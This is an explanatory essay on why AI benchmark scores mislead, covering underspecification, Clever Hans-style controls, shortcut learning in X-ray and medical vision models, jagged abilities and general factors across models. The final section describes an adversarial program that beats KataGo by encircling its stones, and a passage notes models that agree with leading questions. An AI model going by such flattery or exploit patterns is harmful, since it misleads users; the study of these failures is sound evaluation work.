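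When training is underspecified, two models trained in the same way on the same data can get the same score and fail in different places. This differs from cases where the training data reward the wrong rule. One skin-cancer model, for instance, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model trained to get the best possible score would have learned to use them.

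D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β or D separately. In an invented example, a disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 5 days grows at 10% a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 per day and D = 20 days. But the standard equations imply that about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 30% at the peak of the second.

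To look for the same problem in working systems, D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. They checked that all the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. They mainly wanted to know whether the versions' stress-test scores differed from one another and whether the ordinary scores predicted which versions would do best. They were less interested in whether the average score fell.

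In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger classifier trained on far more images was more accurate on both, but its copies also differed much more on some kinds of damaged images than on ordinary ones.

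Language models showed a similar pattern. The team trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team then tested them on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone named by their occupation. The rest of each sentence was enough to settle the answer, and the team measured how much each model still relied on the pronoun's gender. The correlation between this reliance and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Models with stronger correlations were hardly more accurate, so the stereotypes weren't needed for a good score.

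The medical results matter more in practice, though they are less uniform. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Chance could explain most of the variation between copies of a skin-condition model on particular skin types, and D'Amour and colleagues call those results exploratory. They also altered the hospital records given to a model that predicts kidney injury, shifting the recorded times of day and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two copies that differed only in random seed each changed many decisions, but mostly different ones.

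Other researchers had already found that language models trained with different seeds can perform very differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues repeated that result and found that the seed used in the first stage of training matters as well as the one in the last. Their models are old, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in newer models. But a larger model would not by itself solve the tax problem. If it were also trained on the tax law, it might well learn A's rule, but the returns alone would still not favor that rule over B's.

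A stress test result therefore applies only to the model tested, not to other models trained the same way. If a tax office retrains its preparer in the same way and gets the same overall score, it still needs to test the new version on low incomes. Fixing the problem doesn't have to lower the ordinary score, though. In a preliminary experiment, a version of the kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. In the tax example, adding a few low earners to the training data would rule out B without reducing accuracy above 10,000.

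D'Amour and colleagues found most of this by scoring outputs on well-chosen cases, without examining the models' internal workings. Knowing something about how a system works is still one of the best ways to come up with such cases.

### Predicting people without working like them

Matching outputs can also mislead psychologists. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers have presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that it is an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like results. LAPITHS is their framework for assessing such claims.

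The main experiment uses a game in which a player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on the planet, who may hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure slowly change. Psychologists use the game to separate two ways of learning that people combine. One is to repeat whatever led to treasure last time. The other is to take account of which rocket usually goes where, so that treasure found after an unusual flight is a reason to switch rockets.

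Da Pelo and colleagues gave this game to systems built on five general-purpose language models. They had not trained these systems on the human decisions that Centaur had learned from, but each system could retrieve a description of how the game's rewards worked. The score was the average negative log-likelihood of the human choices, which is lower when a system gives more probability to what people chose. Guessing at random between two options scores about 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51, the five systems scored between 0.54 and 0.58, and a standard psychological model of the task scored about 0.61. Centaur therefore typically gave the human choice a probability of about 60%, and the best of the other systems gave it about 58%.

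The scores were close, but Centaur was still ahead, and only its lead over the system based on Llama 4 Maverick was small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison is also approximate, because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated their systems' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Centaur's developers could read them directly from the model.

A control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. The systems had access to the current round's rewards, which people discover only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information for two of the systems, the scores of those two rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to random guessing. This weakens the claim that any good language model can match Centaur, since the systems had information that the players lacked. But it supports the warning about mechanisms, because a system given the rewards may predict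 people's choices fairly well without learning from experience as they do.

Centaur's developers also reported that its internal activity had become more similar to activity in human brains. To test how much such a similarity proves, Da Pelo and colleagues asked three of their systems to write down, for each choice, how active 14 brain regions would be. The answers had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with real brain scans. However, the instructions included an example of a typical pattern, and a system could do well by giving a similar pattern every time. Centaur's developers had used a different method, so the two sets of correlations aren't comparable, but the experiment does show that a high correlation with brain data can be easy to obtain.

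Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur's design with four features that psychological theories attribute to people playing the game. By their count, it had only one, the ability to hold information between the first choice and the reward. It had no human-like limit on memory, did not update its weights as it played, and had no explicit procedure for planning with the rockets' usual destinations. This comparison is a human-manner evaluation, and it suits their purpose because a psychologist who wants to explain human choices needs a model that makes them roughly as people do. A company that only wants to predict its customers' choices could accept all three differences if it had tested Centaur on similar choices.

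## Why does success at one task say less about a machine than about a person?

People often trust each other on much less evidence than 300 correct tax returns. A taxpayer may hire an accountant because she passed a professional exam, even though it took only a day and included none of the taxpayer's paperwork. If a language model passes the same exam, the taxpayer learns less, because a person who can pass usually has many other abilities the exam doesn't test, which the model may lack.

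### What an exam says about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), psychologists have since found that correlations between test scores are overwhelmingly positive across populations and cultures. A single general factor, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation and also predicts how people do in education and at work. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or only a summary of many overlapping ones, but an employer can use it to make predictions either way.

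Suppose exam scores and skill with messy paperwork have a correlation of 0.5 among candidates. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on the exam, roughly the top 2%, the best guess is that she is one standard deviation above average with paperwork, or better than about 84% of candidates. That guess could easily be wrong, but it is much better than a guess made without her exam score.

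The taxpayer also relies on abilities that hardly vary between people. Anyone who passes the exam can almost certainly tell a receipt from a menu, notice that page two is missing, and remember in the afternoon what the client said in the morning. Examiners don't test these abilities because nearly every candidate would get full marks. They can also assume that nobody has memorised every past paper, so the easiest way for a person to pass is usually to learn the rules.

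These assumptions affect the exam's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is meant to. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that people evaluate things mainly to make predictions. Universities, for example, use admission tests because they expect the scores to predict how students will do later. A professional body could check its tax exam by finding out whether accountants with higher marks later make fewer errors.

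Even if the exam passed that check, the result would apply only to accountants. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that is valid for people. The dog would score nothing, partly because it can't read. A test can also overrate a language model, which may have read decades of past papers with their answers and still be unable to tell that page two is missing. To find out how well the exam predicts models' work, somebody would have to compare their marks with their errors on real returns.

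### Guessing from one answer to another

People still guess what a language model can do from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure how they do this, because users decide which tasks to give a model, and its usefulness depends partly on whether they can tell what it is good at.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model can answer every question the first can. But someone who sees it solve multivariable problems may also give it single-variable ones, and so get a larger share of wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

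In the survey, each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. Most random pairs changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a model during the survey to pick pairs that were more likely to change an estimate. They collected 18,972 examples.

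The respondents' revisions were partly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, the early language model that D'Amour and colleagues also used, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggested that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

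Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the answers of eight language models. If people believe with probability *b* that a model will answer a question correctly, the pair scores *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible total, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The weight α reflects how costly errors are. At α = 1, a user should rely on the model when its chance of being right is above 50%, and at α = 99 only when it is above 99%. Three of the eight models show the pattern:

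| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, where the smaller Alpaca came first. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model can do worse where mistakes are serious.

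The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, errors carry so much weight that a model's score is roughly the average doubt people had about the questions it got wrong. The scores mean that, on those questions, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%, so GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to predict. But the calculation compares each model with its own errors and gives GPT-4 almost no credit for making fewer of them, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4's mistakes would do more harm in total. The beliefs at this stage also came from the trained BERT model, not from people watching the eight systems, all of which are now old.

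In three cases, people who saw Llama-2 (70B) answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer another, which it then failed. It correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It correctly answered a question about football players who swapped positions, then got an almost identical question wrong. It correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on but failed to pick out which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

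A smaller experiment in the same paper compared guesses about models with guesses about people. It used only chemistry and logic questions, and the human answers came from 15 people. When respondents were more confident that a person would be right, that person was right more often, but the relationship was less clear for models. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study, suggests that people may have too little experience with language models and that their guesses could improve with practice. That seems plausible, though practice with one model may not help much with the next if it has different weaknesses.

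### Jagged abilities

AI researchers call an uneven profile of abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the field experiment that the term comes from. In it, AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. If the consultants could have told these tasks apart in advance, they could have avoided using AI where it made their work worse.

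In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts AI's uneven abilities with human learning, which usually builds up smoothly from beginner to expert. A research mathematician can also compare two decimals, because she learned decimals along the way. AI systems have solved research-level problems but have also claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

People can also make up for their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) contrasts a student who works harder after a bad mark with a model that repeatedly failed a chess task, although it was an excellent programmer and could have checked its positions with a chess library it had already loaded. The paper accepts that a later model may not have this problem. It argues more broadly that current models lack some of the processes behind human performance, including the ability to monitor their own thinking, and that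 this is why people misjudge them. One remedy it suggests is to build AI that reproduces those processes. This argument for human-like AI requires only that people are used to human methods, not that those methods are better.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, or in which accuracy fell when a model spent more steps on a problem. A taxpayer who pays for a larger model and lets it think for longer will probably get a better tax return, but these studies show that the improvement isn't guaranteed.

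At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. Evaluators first calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each test. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results, so a model that is equally far above or below people on every test has an index of zero. The paper works through an example with two tests, a mathematics competition called AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

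| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, compared with people | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles, compared with people | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the index is half the gap between the two scores. The newer model does better on both tests and is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few to show whether models are becoming smoother in general. They expect jaggedness to last but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weak spots.

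The example also shows how much the index depends on the choice of tests. A model with perfect marks would score 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.57 above it on the puzzles, which gives an index of about 0.47. As models approach full marks, the index will fall toward 0.47 even if the gap between their real abilities in the two areas is growing. The human averages also come from different groups. The mathematics average is for strong students who qualified for a competition, and using a sample of ordinary adults instead would make both models look much more jagged.

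People's abilities are also uneven. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since the best computers beat him. Morris and colleagues accept that their measure is relative. They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, however lopsided that pattern is. A jagged system can therefore do its tasks well, but someone who has seen it do one task will find it harder to guess how it will do on another.

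### A general factor among machines

There is also strong evidence that a model's success at one task can help predict its success at others, because researchers have repeatedly found that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between their tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer got 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. All three percentages are higher than the 40–60%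 typical of people.

The research organisation Epoch AI relies on the same regularity when it combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. One number could not usefully summarise so many tests if their scores were largely unrelated.

Some analyses find more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although it covered only 29 models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but some test scores were still correlated after the researchers allowed for it. Two benchmarks with mathematical content were more closely correlated than the factor predicted. Scores on a test of common sense and a test of truthfulness were negatively correlated after the same adjustment, perhaps because some common beliefs are false.

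The general factor may also look stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their benchmarks were too similar, and decided not to call their factor general intelligence. Krakauer adds that models are not like a random sample of people. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which produces high correlations even if the abilities have no common cause. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks. In Krakauer's most recent group, released from September 2024 onwards, the first factor's share on a set of four benchmarks fell to 64%, but the group had only four models, too few to establish a trend.

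The correlations are still useful despite these objections. Someone choosing between two AI models to prepare a tax return, with no other information, should normally prefer the one that does much better across many benchmarks. But being better than the other model doesn't mean it can handle a particular kind of return.

Suppose four models get 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of wage earners' tax returns right, and 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of self-employed people's. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variation. All four models, including the one that scores best on both tests, could still get every farm return wrong, and these two tests wouldn't reveal it. A test of farm returns would give four zeros, which have no correlation with the other scores because they don't vary.

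Machines can have a stronger general factor than people and still be harder to predict, because a factor describes only abilities that vary. An ability that doesn't vary among accountants, such as noticing a missing page, is usually one they all have, but an ability that doesn't vary among models may be one that none of them has.

Even where abilities do vary, an average score can hide which kinds of tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compare two systems with the same average score, where one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Users would probably forgive the second system and be baffled by the first. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how success changes with difficulty, not just the average.

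### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a benchmark score measures skill, and that with enough training data developers can give a system skill at almost any task without giving it any general ability to reason. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed.

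Suppose two tax preparers both apply a new deduction perfectly. One learned it by reading the law and two worked examples, and the other needed 50,000 completed returns. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent because it needed fewer examples, and it will be more useful when the law changes again. A person's exam score gives some indication of how efficiently they learn, because candidates have had only a few years to study. A model's score gives much less indication of this unless the examiner knows what was in its training data.

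Chollet designed a test called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency more directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles differ, so knowing the answer to one should help little with the next. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive environments in which the player must discover what to do.

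AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, until the first high scores came at the end of 2024. In the figures Morris and colleagues used for their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, and people averaged about 64%.

A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that connects it to the test and may let it take notes or run code. It can be hard to tell whether a good score is due to the model or to the engineers who built the harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, but they admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A taxpayer using an AI tax preparer can ignore this question as long as the preparer has the same harness it was tested with.

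The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-1 is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, does not publish the puzzles it uses for verified scores, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Scores also rose so quickly that anyone who took Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as evidence of a lasting limit would have had to change their mind when its successor came out.

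The scores are weaker evidence about how efficiently the models learn. Once a test is public, developers can train their models on similar puzzles, which makes the real ones less new to the models even if the developers never see them. A later model may score higher because it learns faster or because it has had more practice, and the score alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the model found the rule the puzzle's designer intended, a question researchers have examined with a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC.

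It is also unclear how well ARC scores predict performance on other work. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the first two versions of ARC with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on ARC did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. Votes are a poor measure of accuracy, so ARC may still measure something useful. But someone who wants to know whether a model can learn a new tax rule would do better to have it prepare returns under a rule that took effect after its training ended, and check them, than to rely on its ARC score.

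## What happens when a task that AI does well is slightly changed?

Asking a model to prepare tax returns under a new rule tests whether it can learn. Testers can instead keep the rule and change a detail that doesn't affect the tax, such as the order of the receipts or the taxpayer's name. A model that follows the rule will calculate the same tax, but one that relies on a shortcut may not. Testers can also change one fact that does affect the tax, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes as it should. The classic experiments of this kind were done on a horse more than a century ago.

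### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to add, read, name musical notes and work out dates, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission that included a vet and a circus manager looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then asked the horse the same kinds of questions, sometimes with a questioner who knew the answer and sometimes when nobody present knew it. To test reading, he showed Hans a number on a card that no person could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum.

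| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The questions were no harder in the right-hand column. Pfungst also mixed the two kinds of trial together, so tiredness or a bad mood would have affected both. He concluded that Hans couldn't read, count or add, and must be getting his answers from the people around him.

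To find out how Hans got his answers, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or out of sight. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference.

The details of this control mattered. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse couldn't see, so it looked as if Hans didn't need to see. In another test, the questioner didn't know the answers to 14 calendar questions, but Hans got four right. His keeper was there and happened to know those four.

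Pfungst eventually spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were making these movements. Two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner's head and the horse's hoof separately, to check that the head moved first. Pfungst found that he could control the horse's answers by making the movements on purpose.

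Mitchell (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, complains that AI researchers rarely run controls like these. Most report only a model's benchmark accuracy, without testing for other strategies that could have produced the same score. People who test tax software could easily repeat von Osten's mistake. A tester who has already worked out the return might ask, "She can deduct the home office, can't she?", and a model that tends to agree with its users would get the answer right. Testers could copy Pfungst by having someone who doesn't know the answers write the questions.

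### X-ray classifiers that recognised the source

In 2020 researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and other scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many appeared very accurate. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a problem in how developers had gathered the images. The X-rays of infected patients came from one source and the rest from another, so any difference between the sources also perfectly indicated who was infected.

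DeGrave and colleagues trained their own models in the same way. They took 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites, and the other images from a collection of about 112,000 from a single American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

The team tested two other possible explanations for this drop. Complex models sometimes pick up more accidental patterns than simple ones, so the team tried simpler models, but these did no better at the new hospitals. Images that doctors choose to publish may also show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without any sign of it on their X-rays. The team therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the gap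 remained.

Radiographers put a small letter on an X-ray to mark the left or right side, and the letter's style differed between the sources. The team then swapped these letters between one infected patient's X-ray and one uninfected patient's. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the other. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The letters have nothing to do with the disease, so swapping them would not have affected a model that had learned to recognise COVID-19.

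The models may still have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network to make uninfected patients' X-rays look infected. It made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but also changed the letters and the edges of the images. The original models usually classified the altered images as showing COVID-19. The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

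Testing a model at a new hospital will not always expose a shortcut, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. If more men than women test positive at both the original hospital and the new one, a model can do better at both by recognising the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can learn to do this, and that the ability carries over to new hospitals.

Better data seems to help more than a better network. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told Physics World that the choice of network had made little difference, while changing and improving the data had made a large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports this. It describes classifiers that each look for one shortcut in a collection of X-rays. They showed that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a collection that computer scientists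 had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

### Medical questions without the picture

These older classifiers each did one job. Newer, general models can read a patient's history, look at a scan and discuss both. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions from medical journals. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's score fell only from 81% to 68% on one set of questions and from 87% to 83% on another.

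A good score without the image doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut, since a patient's history may be enough for a diagnosis. So the researchers picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it. Random guessing would get 20%. Some of GPT-5's success without the image came from the answer options. The researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which would normally make a question easier. The model's score with the image rose to 91%, but its score without the image fell to 20%.

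GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images, the lowest score of the group, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is probably the best behaviour for a doctor's assistant.

A model that guesses when it has no image may still use the image when it has one. When the options were reordered, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image, but eight more right with it. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a different option correct and leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%.

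Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of brittle visual shortcuts, though they admit that the new images may have been harder to read. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 was using the images, because its scores on the two versions add up to 135%. A model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and since the correct answers differ, its scores couldn't add up to more than 100%.

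Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used a better control. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a patient had a particular condition, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. The second patient had either the same diagnosis as the first or the opposite one. The replacement was an ordinary X-ray, so there was no particular reason for it to be harder to read. A perfect reader would change its answer whenever the diagnosis changed, and only then.

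| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed: same diagnosis | Correct answers changed: opposite diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, which gets no image | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

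LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same diagnosis as when it had the opposite one. The top three models clearly used the images, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers after the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, did better overall than two of the systems that could process images. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions where every patient had the condition asked about, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. A developer who reported only that group's results could make such a model look like an expert.

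Lotfinia and colleagues checked whether the answers had changed because some X-rays were taken from the front and others from the back. They found the same pattern when they compared only X-rays taken from the same side, and again in a second collection of images. They also replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat. Gemma usually responded, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

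The experiment shows that Gemma and the other two models that used the images read X-rays much less well than doctors. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. But the experiment doesn't show that the three models were relying on shortcuts, because a model that looks at the right part of the lung but often misreads it would also keep many answers that it should change. All eight systems in the study were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may not apply to the best commercial models of 2026.

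### Analogies in an altered alphabet

If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people say pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did nearly as well as people or better on four sets of analogy problems, including puzzles like this one. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis suspected that the familiar alphabet was helping the model, since its training text must have contained a huge number of alphabetical sequences.

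They kept the puzzle but changed the alphabet. Suppose *b* and *u* trade places, so that the alphabet starts *a, u, c, d* and later runs *r, s, t, b, v*. If *auc* changes to *aud*, then *rst* should change to *rsb*. Somebody who answers *rsu* has used the ordinary alphabet. In a second version, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters.

Mitchell reports that people did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The researchers also altered number puzzles and analogies between stories, and in most cases people again handled the changes much better than the models.

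Testing people was essential here, because people can fail altered problems too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers but right when it is about who is old enough to drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. If failing one version of a problem were enough to show that someone can't reason, Wason's puzzle would show that most people can't. A drop in a model's score is more informative when people's scores don't drop after the same change.

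Even then, the change may have made the problem harder for a reason unrelated to analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that finding the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet requires careful counting, which language models were bad at. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles about as well as people if it could write and run code. This resembles Firestone's advice to remove a suspected obstacle and test again. The result suggests that at least part of the original failure came from trouble keeping track of letters. But a user whose model can't run code still gets the wrong answer.

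Psychologists have had similar arguments about babies, and Mitchell recounts one. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and the infants nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made the climber bounce in the scenes with the other character instead, the infants preferred that character.

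The 2007 study's lead author replied that the second team's puppets might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The experiment that exposed the hidden cue in the first study may itself have been flawed. An altered test of an AI model likewise needs checking as carefully as the original, and one round of altered testing is unlikely to settle much.

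### Taxi routes with detours

Language models can also appear to have learned the map of a place. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and several colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, it produced a route one turn at a time. Nearly all of its routes used real streets and reached the destination.

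The researchers then added detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with a different legal one. The model had to continue from there, with the same streets and destination. When they did this at about 1% of turns, the share of successful routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A route has many turns, so far more than 1% of the journeys included a detour. Still, the model often failed to recover from one unexpected turn, which a driver who knows Manhattan can do.

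They also reconstructed the street map that the model's routes implied. It contained many streets that don't exist, including some that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The model's ordinary directions gave no sign of this. Because the researchers inferred the map from the routes, it doesn't prove that the network stores a map like it.

The model had learned mainly from efficient routes, which rarely show how to recover from a wrong turn. A version trained on routes that wandered at random handled detours much better. So the failure was due at least partly to the training data, and it isn't evidence that such networks can never learn a city. Similarly, an AI tax preparer trained only on tidy returns might do very well until a client corrects a figure halfway through, and then fail to update everything that depends on it.

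### Beating a superhuman Go program

Burden asks what people should conclude about a hypothetical chess program that can beat the world champion but loses to an amateur. Something very similar has happened in the board game Go.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly until it found a weakness, and eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker wasn't good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily.

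The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo seems to treat those stones as safe until it is too late to save them. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. It also worked against other leading Go programs.

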